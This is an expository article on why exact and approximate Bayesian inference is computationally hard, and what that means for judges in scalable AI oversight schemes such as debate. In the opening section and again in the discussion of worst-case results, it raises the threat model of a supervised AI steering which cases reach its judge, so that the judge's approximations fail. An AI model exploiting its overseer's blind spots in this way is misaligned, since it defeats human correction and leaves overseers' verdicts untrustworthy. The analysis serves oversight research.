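# Computational limits on Bayesian judgment in AI oversight

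## The ideal Bayesian judge and the complexity terms needed to assess it

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily evaluate. Most proposed solutions include a judge, which is a person or an AI, usually weaker than the system being supervised. The judge examines the system's output, evidence about it or arguments over it, and gives a verdict such as approve or reject. Bayes' rule is the standard from probability theory for how the judge should weigh evidence. Results in computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they need, imply that no feasible procedure meets this standard in general if some widely believed conjectures hold.

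An ideal Bayesian judge updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule on everything it observes, with no limit on computation. Real judges have limited time. Neyman (2024) argues in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that, under such limits, we should look for the best method someone could actually carry out, as computer scientists already do for auctions and games. In AI oversight, little may be lost when a judge only approximates the ideal, provided its errors are small and scattered. But the system under supervision may have some control over which cases reach the judge, and may produce the ones where the approximation is bad.

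### Bayes' rule on a single test result

Suppose an evaluator must decide whether to accept a piece of code that an AI has written. In the evaluator's experience 5% of such code is unsafe. That figure is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the new evidence comes in. The evaluator then runs a security scanner that flags 80% of unsafe code and 10% of safe code. These two figures are likelihoods: the probability of the observed evidence if a given hypothesis is true. The scanner flags the code. Writing $U$ for "unsafe" and $F$ for "flagged", Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence:

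$$P(U \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid U)\,P(U)}{P(F \mid U)\,P(U) + P(F \mid \text{safe})\,P(\text{safe})} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.30.$$

In whole numbers, 50 of 1,000 pieces of code are unsafe, and the scanner flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe pieces, so 40 of the 135 flagged pieces are unsafe.

An ideal judge can still make mistakes. The flagged code is fine seven times out of ten, and an ideal judge who sees only the flag cannot tell which times those are. The judge is ideal because its 30% confidence is exactly right given the prior and the likelihoods. If either is wrong, the posterior will be wrong too, even if the arithmetic is correct.

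To reach a verdict, the evaluator must also weigh the consequences of each possible error. If approving unsafe code is ten times as bad as rejecting safe code, the evaluator should reject whenever the probability of "unsafe" exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, so the flag alone is enough to justify rejection. A fairly large error in the probability can therefore leave the verdict unchanged, provided the probability is not close to the threshold.

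### Where the sum comes from

With one hypothesis and one test, the calculation can be done by hand. It gets harder when there are several pieces of evidence that depend on one another. Neyman gives the example of a patient who takes five tests for a disease, where a false positive on one test makes a false positive on another more likely. Treating the results as independent would shift the patient's belief too far.

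The standard way to write down such dependencies is a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities given its parents (the variables with arrows pointing into it). Together, the tables define a joint distribution over the variables. Bayesian networks have long had practical uses, such as updating beliefs about students' skills from what the students say and do (Mislevy, Almond and colleagues, 2013, *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment*). In alignment research, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) models the human evaluator as someone who does inference in a Bayesian network. It presents this model as a simplified test case, not as a theory of how people think.

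The code example extends to five yes-or-no variables:

- $V$: the request to the AI was vague (probability 0.3).
- $L$: the code uses an unfamiliar library (probability 0.2).
- $U$: the code is unsafe (probability 0.12 if the request was vague, 0.02 if it was clear).
- $F$: the scanner flags the code.
- $W$: a second AI model, which reviews the code, issues a warning.

Scanner and reviewer have the same error rates here. Each raises an alarm on 80% of unsafe code. On safe code each raises a false alarm 30% of the time if the library is unfamiliar and 5% of the time otherwise, and once $U$ and $L$ are fixed their alarms are independent. The numbers agree with the first example: the prior for "unsafe" still comes to 5%, and each instrument still has a false-alarm rate of 10% overall. The joint distribution is a product of the five tables,

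$$P(v, l, u, f, w) = P(v)\,P(l)\,P(u \mid v)\,P(f \mid u, l)\,P(w \mid u, l),$$

and twelve numbers suffice to specify it, where a full list of the probabilities of all combinations would need thirty-one.

Now both alarms go off. The evaluator wants the probability of $U$ but does not know $V$ or $L$, and nothing in Bayes' rule permits guessing them. The evaluator has to consider every way they could have turned out, work out how probable each one is together with the two alarms, and add:

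$$P(U{=}1 \mid F{=}1, W{=}1) = \frac{\sum_{v,l} P(v, l, U{=}1, F{=}1, W{=}1)}{\sum_{u}\sum_{v,l} P(v, l, u, F{=}1, W{=}1)}.$$

| Request | Library | Code unsafe, both alarms | Code safe, both alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| vague | unfamiliar | 0.0046 | 0.0048 |
| vague | familiar | 0.0184 | 0.0005 |
| clear | unfamiliar | 0.0018 | 0.0123 |
| clear | familiar | 0.0072 | 0.0014 |
| **Sum** | | **0.0320** | **0.0190** |

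The posterior is 0.032 / 0.051, or about 63%. An evaluator who ignored the library and treated the two alarms as independent would get 77%. The difference comes from the unfamiliar-library rows, which hold nine tenths of the "safe" total. An unfamiliar library can cause both false alarms, so the second alarm adds less evidence than it would if the alarms were independent. Under a rule that suspends the AI system at 70%, this evaluator would suspend it, but the ideal judge would not.

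Two unobserved variables make four rows, and $k$ of them make $2^k$, which is over a billion at $k = 30$ and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe at $k = 300$. A serious review of a large program has many more unknowns than that. More generally, Neyman writes that exact inference requires a sum or integral over a space with one dimension per category of evidence.

Computing the likelihood of the evidence can require a second sum. The example stated that the scanner flags 80% of unsafe code, but a judge often knows how a piece of evidence is produced without having such a figure. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, gives the case of a regulator who understands a drug trial's design and laboratory procedures but has no table of each result's probability for a safe or a dangerous drug. Liu represents the process as a program that takes the true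 state of the world and $r$ random bits and outputs a signal. The likelihood of a signal is the fraction of the $2^r$ random strings that lead to it. Running the program once is easy, but finding that fraction exactly may require running it on every string.

$2^k$ measures the work required by the most obvious method, so it doesn't establish that Bayesian judgment is infeasible. In the table above, for example, $V$ affects only $U$, so the evaluator can sum over $V$ once to get the 5% prior and then ignore vague requests. Showing that no method does much better than the obvious one requires a different kind of argument and the terms to state it.

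### The complexity classes

Complexity theorists rate an algorithm by how its running time grows with the size $n$ of the input. They count elementary steps rather than seconds so that the rating does not depend on the computer. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in time that grows at most as a polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates the contrast between polynomial and exponential growth with a salad bar. Picking every ingredient that tastes good by itself takes one look at each. But ingredients interact, and finding the best salad by trying every combination means imagining $2^n - 1$ salads. With 30 ingredients, at one salad a second, that takes about 34 years. Faster hardware helps little. At a billion salads a second, 50 ingredients take 13 days and 60 take 37 years.

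Most of the classes that matter for judges can be explained with a single logical formula:

$$(a \text{ or } b) \text{ and } (\text{not } a \text{ or } c) \text{ and } (\text{not } b \text{ or not } c).$$

Its three variables have eight possible settings, and exactly two make it true: $a$ and $c$ true with $b$ false, and the reverse.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Checking whether a particular setting makes a formula true is in P, since it takes only one pass through the formula. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting makes a formula true. For the formula above the answer is yes, and either of the two settings is a certificate. For a formula with hundreds of variables,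 such a setting may be very hard to find but is still easy to check.

#P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of counting problems that belong to NP questions, for example how many settings make the formula true. Here the count is two. PP is the class of majority questions: do more than half of the settings make it true? Two out of eight is not a majority, so the answer is no. Of all the classes, these two look the most like Bayesian judgment. Whether the code in the example is more likely unsafe than safe depends on which column of the table has the larger total, and that is a majority question in which some rows carry more weight than others.

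PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. A typical example is deciding whether a player can force a win in a game. Suppose one player sets $a$, an opponent sets $b$, and the first player then sets $c$, trying to make the formula true. The first player cannot force a win with this formula. If $a$ is true, the opponent makes $b$ true, and no value of $c$ works. If $a$ is false, the opponent makes $b$ false, and the first clause fails. Deciding whether the first player can force a win in such games, with many variables and many turns, is the standard hard problem in PSPACE.

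The other two classes, BPP and PP, are defined by randomised algorithms. BPP contains the yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve using random numbers, answering correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. Repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer makes the probability of error as small as desired. For example, an algorithm can test whether two complicated algebraic expressions are the same polynomial by substituting random numbers and checking whether the results agree. PP requires only a bare majority of runs to be correct, and that majority can be so slim (one setting in $2^n$) that no feasible number of repetitions would reveal it.

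SZK (statistical zero knowledge) is the class of problems where a prover of unlimited power can convince a fast, randomised verifier that the answer is "yes" while revealing almost nothing else. The standard example is Statistical Difference. Its input is a pair of programs that each produce random outputs, and the task is to tell whether the two output distributions are far apart or nearly the same. One program could generate the evidence a judge would see if the code were safe, and the other the evidence if it were unsafe. The task would then be to tell whether the evidence carries any information about whether the code is safe.

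P lies inside both BPP and NP, which both lie inside PP, and PP lies inside PSPACE. BPP also lies inside SZK. The hardness results about Bayesian judges all assume that some of these classes differ, and Liu compares the strength of these assumptions. The weakest is that P differs from PP. It follows from the conjecture that P differs from NP, which follows from the assumption that BPP differs from SZK. This last assumption matters in practice to cryptographers because several cryptosystems rely on problems in SZK being hard.

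Nobody has published a proof that P differs from NP. In late November 2026, *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026) still described the question as unsolved, while *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported talk of unpublished AI results. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which researchers had regarded as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The conjecture concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers. If the table records which workers can do which jobs, the permanent counts the ways of giving every worker a job. The proofs show that circuits made only of additions and multiplications need more than polynomial size to compute it. Computing the permanent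 is among the hardest problems in #P, so this result is evidence that counting is hard. It does not prove that counting is hard for all algorithms, because an algorithm that manipulates individual bits is not restricted to adding and multiplying.

### What a reduction proves

Proofs of hardness almost always use reductions, rather than showing directly that every possible algorithm for a problem is slow. A reduction is a fast translation of every instance of one problem into an instance of another that has the same answer.

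A SAT formula can express the problem of colouring a map with three colours so that neighbouring countries differ. For each country and each colour, the formula has a variable that is true if the country has that colour. Its clauses require every country to have a colour and forbid neighbours to share one. Some setting of the variables makes the formula true exactly when the map has a valid colouring. A fast algorithm for SAT would therefore give a fast algorithm for map colouring, so if map colouring has no fast algorithm, neither does SAT.

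To show that a new problem is hard, one translates a problem already believed hard into it, not the other way around. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in this way, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Complete problems are the hardest in their class. Deciding whether a majority of settings satisfy a formula is complete for PP, and counting the settings that do is complete for #P.

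If a Bayesian judge's task is NP-hard, then a method that performed it quickly and correctly on every input could also be used to solve SAT and every other problem in NP quickly. This is a worst-case result, so most inputs may still be easy. Liu makes the same point about his own theorems, noting that the likelihoods for particular sources of evidence may have structure that allows efficient Bayesian choice. How reassuring this is depends on who chooses the inputs. A doctor whose cases arise naturally can reasonably hope that the worst ones are rare, but a judge has less reason to hope so when the cases come from a capable AI with an interest in the verdict.

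### Three jobs for a judge

The phrase "a judge who weighs the evidence" can refer to tasks that differ greatly in difficulty, and a hardness result about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

The most demanding task for a Bayesian judge is to compute a posterior over the whole question. The evaluator in *Eliciting latent knowledge* must do this, inferring a joint distribution over every node of a Bayesian network from a video and a list of actions. Other proposals give the task to a machine. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes Scientist AI, a design in which a neural network approximates the Bayesian answer because averaging over all possible theories is intractable. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a safety argument for such a network.

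A less demanding task is to assign probabilities to small, local claims and let a protocol combine them. In the protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one AI breaks a problem into subclaims and another assigns each a probability, with human judgment needed only for a small claim at the end. In factored cognition, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes as a close relative of debate, a person similarly splits a hard task into subtasks that each take a manageable time, but the answers need not be probabilities.

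Finally, a judge may only have to check a finished argument. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) have a model point out flaws in an answer, reasoning that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one. In the protocol from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a user accepts an AI's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a bounded chance of letting a false claim through.

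Assessing local claims and checking finished arguments can overlap. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the competing AIs write out a complete argument, and the judge checks a fixed number of small steps, however long the argument is. But the paper also allows the human's answer to each step to be random, "yes" with some probability, and then the judge is in effect supplying a probability for a local claim.

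Debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, is the proposal most often discussed in terms of computational complexity. In its founding theorem, the judge is a checker. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, replace the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm $H$ that reads a statement and outputs one bit, true or false. They show that such a judge can decide any question in PSPACE when debaters of unlimited power play perfectly. The proof uses no prior, likelihood or posterior. More recent work, such as *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), starts from the same kind of judge.

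Bayesian inference can therefore be hard without contradicting the debate theorem, which does not show that a debate judge can do such inference unaided. The difficulty can still matter at the last step of a debate, which the judge must decide. The prover-estimator paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and their co-authors gives an example in which a dispute over a large code change narrows to which version of a library the production environment runs. A judge can look that up, and $H$ is a fair model of someone doing so. If the dispute narrows instead to whether two alarms on a piece of code make it more likely unsafe than safe, the judge must weigh evidence, and whether a polynomial-time $H$ can stand in for that judge depends on how hard the posterior is to compute. Irving and his co-authors call their complexity arguments only analogies and leave it to experiments to show how well people judge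 real debates.

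## Why posteriors are hard to compute, exactly or approximately

Suppose a system may have any of three faults, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each present with probability 1/2 independently of the others. One test fails whenever $a$ or $b$ is present, and another fails whenever $b$ or $c$ is. Both tests fail, and a judge wants to know how probable fault $b$ is. The judge has learned that the formula

$$\varphi = (a \text{ or } b) \text{ and } (b \text{ or } c)$$

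is true. Five of the eight settings of the variables make it true: the four in which $b$ is true, and the one in which $b$ is false while $a$ and $c$ are both true. All eight were equally likely to begin with, so $P(\varphi) = 5/8$ and $P(b \mid \varphi) = 4/5$.

Listing the settings takes a few seconds here. The proofs that no shortcut works in general start from examples built like this one.

### Writing a formula as a Bayesian network

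Any logical formula can become a Bayesian network. Park and Darwiche devised the version used here, and Kwisthout and de Campos set it out in their *Lecture notes* on the complexity of such networks. Each variable of the formula becomes a node with no parents that is true with probability 1/2. Each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a node whose parents are its inputs and whose probability table is simply its truth table, so every entry is 0 or 1. The fault example needs six nodes: three for the faults, one for each test, and one that is true when both tests fail. In general, if $m$ of the $2^n$ settings make a formula true, its final node has probability

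$$P(\varphi) = \frac{m}{2^n}.$$

The network has one node per variable and one per connective, and no node has more than two parents, so it is hardly bigger than the formula. A computer can write it down quickly even when $2^n$ is very large.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. The reason, as *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains, is that networks can encode satisfiability problems. Cooper's reduction starts from 3SAT, an NP-complete version of SAT in which the formula joins clauses by "and", and each clause joins three variables or negated variables by "or". An inference program can solve 3SAT by computing $P(\varphi)$ in a network that encodes the formula, because $P(\varphi)$ is zero exactly when no setting of the variables makes the formula true. The fault formula has $P(\varphi) = 5/8$, so it is satisfiable.

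The argument applies even before there is any evidence to condition on, because the quantity that is hard to compute is the prior probability of an event that depends on many others, such as a whole battery of tests failing.

### An exact posterior is a count

Cooper's reduction only checks whether $P(\varphi)$ is zero. The exact value of $P(\varphi)$ also gives the number of satisfying settings, $m = 2^n P(\varphi)$. Counting these settings is the standard complete problem for #P, so exact inference is #P-hard as well as NP-hard.

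Posteriors reveal the count too, if the judge can ask for several in a row. In the fault example, $P(b \mid \varphi)$ is 4/5. Suppose $b$ is indeed present. Then $a$ has probability 1/2, since with $b$ there both tests fail whatever $a$ is. Suppose $a$ is present too, and $c$ again has probability 1/2. Multiplying,

$$P(a, b, c \mid \varphi) = \tfrac{4}{5} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{5}.$$

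The satisfying settings are equally probable, so if one has probability 1/5, there are five. The same procedure works for any satisfiable formula with $n$ variables, as long as each step picks a value with a nonzero posterior. A judge who could supply $n$ exact posteriors could therefore count the satisfying settings.

Counting is also enough to get the posterior, so computing an exact posterior is equivalent to counting, apart from a final division. Kwisthout and de Campos replace each probability in a table with equally likely branches, so an entry of 3/10 becomes three branches out of ten. The probability of any event is then the number of branches that lead to it, divided by the total. A posterior is the ratio of two such numbers, which is 4/5 in the fault example.

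The fault formula contains no "not", so making every variable true satisfies it. But Cozman and Mauá (2016), in *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages*, report that deciding whether such a formula has more than a given number $k$ of satisfying settings is still PP-complete. A judge may easily find one explanation that fits all the evidence ("everything is broken") and still have no feasible way to compute how probable the other explanations are given that evidence.

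Deciding whether a probability is above one half, without computing its exact value, is PP-complete. Hardness follows directly from the construction, since $P(\varphi) > 1/2$ exactly when most settings satisfy the formula. Cozman and Mauá note that this majority question was known to be PP-complete for clauses of unlimited length, but in 2016 nobody knew whether that held with three variables per clause. If the question is instead whether at least $k$ settings satisfy the formula, it is PP-complete even with three variables per clause.

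For the other half, one needs a fast randomised procedure that says "yes" more than half the time exactly when the posterior is above one half. For the fault example, toss three coins to set $a$, $b$ and $c$. If the formula comes out false, toss another coin to choose the answer. If it comes out true, answer "yes" when $b$ is true and "no" when it is false. The chance of "yes" is 4/8 from the settings with $b$ true plus half of 3/8 from the extra coin, which makes 11/16. For any hypothesis $h$ and evidence $e$ the chance is

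$$\frac{1}{2} + P(e)\left(P(h \mid e) - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

This is on the correct side of one half, as PP requires, but the margin shrinks as $P(e)$ does. Kwisthout and de Campos note in *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks* that the threshold question stays PP-complete even if there is no evidence, or if each variable has only a few possible values.

### Absolute and relative error

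Cooper's theorem sent researchers looking for approximate methods, special cases and heuristics, according to *A Randomized Approximation Algorithm of Logic Sampling*, an early paper on one such method. How much approximation helps depends on how one measures the error. If $p$ is the true probability, an estimate $v$ has absolute error at most $\varepsilon$ when

$$p - \varepsilon \le v \le p + \varepsilon,$$

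and relative error at most $\varepsilon$ when

$$\frac{p}{1+\varepsilon} \le v \le p\,(1+\varepsilon).$$

For the posterior of 0.8 in the fault example and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first condition allows estimates from 0.7 to 0.9, and the second allows estimates from about 0.73 to 0.88. The two conditions differ far more for small probabilities. If a formula with sixty variables has a single satisfying setting, a random setting satisfies it with probability about $10^{-18}$. An estimate of zero then has negligible absolute error, but it fails the second condition for every $\varepsilon$ because that condition's lower bound is above zero.

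An estimate that meets the relative condition also meets the absolute one with the same $\varepsilon$, since probabilities never exceed 1. The relative condition is too strict to guarantee even without evidence. It requires the estimate to be zero when the formula is unsatisfiable and positive when it is satisfiable, so a fast method that met it would solve SAT.

Relative approximation is NP-hard, but it seems to be easier than exact counting. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, showed that even approximating the number of satisfying settings is intractable for most of the restricted families of formulas he studied. Huggins's reading of this result, that relative approximation is #P-complete and so as hard as exact counting, seems too strong. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, argue that accepting both a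 relative error and a small chance of failure makes the problem easier, given an oracle for NP (an imaginary device that answers any NP question in one step). This is the only relaxation of exact counting they find that provably helps. A judge without an oracle still faces an NP-hard problem.

### Sampling, with and without evidence

Absolute error is a different matter as long as there is no evidence. Go through the network from parents to children and draw each variable at random according to its table, which gives one simulated case. Repeat, and report the fraction of cases in which the event of interest happened. This is forward sampling, also known as logic sampling. Chebyshev's inequality, a basic bound on how far an average strays from its mean, guarantees an absolute error of at most $\varepsilon$ except with probability $\delta$ once the number of cases reaches

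$$N = \frac{1}{4\varepsilon^2\delta}.$$

For an error of 0.05 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, $N$ is 2,000, so 2,000 simulated systems are enough to estimate the probability that both tests fail. Because the formula doesn't depend on the size of the network, 2,000 would also be enough with ten thousand faults and tests, though each system would take longer to simulate.

However, making the error small enough is at least as hard as counting exactly. Kwisthout (2016) points out in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that if the absolute error is below $1/2^{n+1}$, rounding the estimate to the nearest multiple of $1/2^n$ gives the exact count. Sampling gets two decimal places with little computation, but each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many sampled cases.

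Judges need posteriors, and the obvious way to estimate one by sampling is rejection sampling, in which the judge simulates cases as before, discards those that contradict the evidence, and looks at the rest. This works well in the fault example because both tests fail in five cases out of eight. To keep 2,000 cases, the judge simulates about 3,200, and $b$ is present in about four fifths of those kept.

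Now suppose the evidence consists of twenty independent conditions, each with probability one half. All twenty hold in about one in a million simulated cases (one in $2^{20}$), so getting 2,000 usable cases takes about two billion simulations. With sixty conditions, getting one usable case takes about $10^{18}$ simulations. The number of simulations needed is inversely proportional to the probability of the evidence, and detailed evidence is nearly always improbable. The exact contents of a log file or a long argument were very unlikely in advance under every hypothesis the judge is considering, including the true one.

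Estimating the two parts of Bayes' rule separately doesn't avoid this problem. Forward sampling estimates $P(h, e)$ and $P(e)$ to within a small absolute error, and the posterior is their ratio. But if both probabilities are around one in a million, both estimates will almost certainly be zero after 2,000 simulated cases. Pradhan and Dagum (1996), in *Optimal Monte Carlo Estimation of Belief Network Inference*, observe that estimating the two parts to within an absolute error does not in general give an estimate of the posterior with any kind of error bound. Estimating them to within a relative error would, but guaranteeing that is NP-hard.

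Likelihood weighting wastes less than rejection sampling because it keeps every simulated case. The judge fixes the evidence at its observed values, draws only the unobserved variables, and weights each case by the probability of the evidence in that case. In the earlier example, where code set off both a scanner and an AI reviewer, the two alarms together have a prior probability of 5%, so rejection sampling discards nineteen cases in twenty. Under likelihood weighting, a case with unsafe code gets weight $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, one with safe code and an unfamiliar library gets $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$, and one with safe code and a familiar library gets 0.0025.

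In the fault example, though, the evidence node's table contains only zeros and ones, so every sample gets a weight of 0 or 1, and a weight of 0 has the same effect as rejecting the sample. Pradhan and Dagum note that likelihood weighting and logic sampling both take exponential time when the hypothesis or the evidence is rare.

None of this proves that the problem itself is hard. If the twenty conditions are independent, the judge can handle them one at a time without sampling.

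### Why no method can guarantee even a rough posterior

In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can approximate posteriors in every network with a guaranteed absolute error below 1/2. Kwisthout reports that this holds even with one evidence variable and at most three parents per variable, because a method with such a guarantee could be used to decide 3SAT.

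Keeping the error within 1/2 is easy, because a judge who ignores the evidence and always answers "50%" is never off by more than that. So the theorem rules out any guarantee better than this judge's.

The fault formula illustrates the argument. Suppose a fast program takes any network and one piece of evidence and returns a posterior within 0.49 of the correct value. In this example, the evidence is that the formula is true.

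1. Ask for the posterior of $b$. If the program returns 1/2 or more, the true posterior cannot be 0, so some satisfying setting has $b$ true. If it returns less than 1/2, the true posterior cannot be 1, so some satisfying setting has $b$ false. Give $b$ the value that the answer supports.
2. Substitute that value into the formula. What remains is a shorter formula, still satisfiable if the original was. Build its network and ask about the next variable.
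3. When every variable has a value, check the complete setting against the original formula.

The true posterior of $b$ is 0.8, so the program may return 0.35. If it does, the judge sets $b$ to false, the less likely value, and the formula shrinks to "$a$ and $c$". The true posterior of $a$ is now 1, so the program must return at least 0.51, and the judge sets $a$ to true. The same happens with $c$. The final setting, with $a$ and $c$ true and $b$ false, satisfies the formula. The error of 0.45 in the program's answer about $b$ did no harm because the method only needs to avoid values that no satisfying setting has.

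If the formula is unsatisfiable, the evidence has probability zero, and the program may return anything or run past its time limit. Either way, the judge finds no satisfying setting, because none exists. For $n$ variables, the procedure uses $n$ calls to the program and one easy check, so a fast program with a guaranteed error below 1/2 would solve 3SAT fast.

Approximation is still hard if the program uses randomness and succeeds only most of the time. The judge can run it repeatedly at each step and take the median answer, which makes failure as rare as desired, and the final check catches any wrong choice that remains. So, as Huggins states, no randomised polynomial-time method can approximate posteriors in all networks unless such methods can solve every problem in NP.

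When there is no evidence to condition on, forward sampling can estimate any probability in any network to within 0.05 from 2,000 simulated cases. But no feasible method can guarantee an estimate within 0.49 once there is even one evidence variable. Conditioning on the formula being true is hard because it requires information about the settings that satisfy it, and there may be very few of them or none.

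### "People merely approximate"

Cognitive scientists faced this problem before anyone raised it for AI oversight. Many of them model perception, language learning and reasoning as Bayesian inference. Critics objected that brains could not do these computations in a realistic time. A common reply was that people only approximate the computations.

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximation by itself does not make a computation tractable. Their example is the most probable explanation, which is the joint setting of all the hypotheses that has the highest posterior probability. Finding this setting is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the highest, or one whose posterior reaches $q$, for every $q$ between 0 and 1. They grant that people use quick, inexact methods, but the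 hardness results show that a computation isn't necessarily feasible just because it is inexact.

A closely related problem is also intractable in general under several meanings of "approximate". The problem is to find the best explanation when some variables are neither observed nor in need of explaining. Kwisthout (2015), in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*, considered four kinds of approximation, all of them intractable in general. The first three require an answer that is nearly as probable as the best explanation, agrees with it on most variables, or ranks among the best few. The fourth requires a randomised method that finds the best explanation with high probability. For the second kind, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to get even one variable of the best explanation right.

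Modellers routinely run approximate algorithms, which often finish quickly with good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues reply in their letter that these algorithms do well on some inputs, while the models are stated for all inputs. The algorithms succeed on the inputs for which the problem was already tractable. In philosophy, Levy (2023) makes a related point about rationality in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational*, arguing that the mind cannot be viewed as approximating Bayesian rationality on a reasonable understanding of approximation.

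The argument also applies to AI judges, because the theorems cover every polynomial-time method, whatever runs it. The claim that an overseer will be close to Bayesian, though not exactly Bayesian, needs support from facts about the cases the overseer meets.

Such support may well exist, since real cases are not arbitrary 3SAT formulas. This is the best reply to the hardness results. In *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning*, Dagum and Horvitz (1992) accepted that worst-case intractability is unavoidable but denied that it invalidates work on faster inference, and they broke hard networks into easier pieces. *Inference in Multilayer Networks via Large Deviation Bounds* (1998) gives another example, for large layered networks where each variable has very many parents. The parents' influences average out, so the paper's algorithms can compute upper and lower bounds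 on probabilities that become exact as the number of parents grows.

Kwisthout and colleagues agree that the solution is to restrict the problem. They ask modellers to name the restriction, prove that it makes the problem tractable, and give reasons to think that people's actual problems satisfy it. Their example is a limit on treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from a tree. Under this limit, even the exact calculation is fast. The last step is the hard one for an overseer, because a good record on past cases is evidence that those cases were tractable, but weaker evidence about new kinds of cases.

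### Which restrictions rescue sampling

Kwisthout's 2016 paper applies this programme to sampling. It examines which quantities, when small or bounded, allow a running time that is exponential only in those quantities and polynomial in everything else. Restrictions on the evidence and on the numbers in the probability tables help with sampling, whereas restrictions on the shape of the graph make exact inference tractable.

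| What is bounded | Can sampling approximate the posterior in feasible time? |
|---|---|
| The error allowed, and nothing else | No, even with one evidence variable and three parents per variable |
| The error, and how improbable the evidence is | Yes, by rejection sampling |
| The spread of probabilities within each table | No |
| That spread, the error and the number of evidence variables | Yes, by the bounded-variance algorithm |
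| The error and the total strength of the dependencies | Yes |

The paper also lists the error together with the posterior itself, because a modest number of samples will estimate a posterior that isn't tiny. That result counts samples drawn from the posterior, and drawing them is the hard part. Dagum and Horvitz distinguish generating cases that agree with the evidence from scoring those cases, and attribute the difficulty to generating them. Adding a warning light to the fault example shows the problem. The light comes on with probability 0.6 if $b$ is present and 0.4 if it is not, so its posterior always lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and is never tiny. But an estimate of it with error below 0.1 would give the posterior of $b$ with error below 1/2, and guaranteeing that accuracy for $b$ is NP-hard.

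The last row of the table goes back to *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993). Dagum and Horvitz give a running time that grows with the eighth power of a product of ratios, one for each variable. Each ratio is the largest probability the variable's table can give it as its unobserved parents vary, divided by the smallest. In the code example, each alarm contributes $0.8/0.05 = 16$ and "unsafe" contributes $0.12/0.02 = 6$, so the product is 1,536 and its eighth power is about $10^{25}$. A guarantee of polynomial time can therefore be useless in practice, even for a network that an evaluator can solve by hand with a four-row table.

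But more evidence tends to lower the product. If the evaluator learns that the library is unfamiliar, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 30%. Each alarm's ratio then falls to $0.8/0.3$, or about 2.7, and the product falls to about 43. By contrast, every further observation makes rejection sampling less efficient.

### The bounded-variance algorithm

*An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) gives the most useful positive result, an algorithm for networks without extreme probabilities, meaning those arbitrarily close to 0. Dagum and Luby had earlier proved approximation hard, and here they identified extreme probabilities as a source of the difficulty. Pradhan and Dagum describe the algorithm as a form of likelihood weighting with two changes.

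Ordinary likelihood weighting draws the hypothesis at random, so if the hypothesis is rare, hardly any simulated cases will contain it. The bounded-variance algorithm instead estimates $P(e)$ in one run, with only the evidence fixed, and $P(h, e)$ in another, with the hypothesis fixed as well. It then divides the second estimate by the first to get $P(h \mid e)$. Every case in the second run contains the hypothesis, and the weights account for its rarity.

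The other change is a rule for when to stop. Divide each weight by the largest value it could possibly take, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and keep a running total. Stop when the total reaches

$$\frac{4(\mathrm{e}-2)(1+\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta},$$

where $\mathrm{e} \approx 2.718$. The average weight, scaled back up, then has relative error at most $\varepsilon$ except with probability $\delta$. The judge need not know in advance how many cases that will take, which is fortunate, because the number depends on the very probability the judge is trying to estimate.

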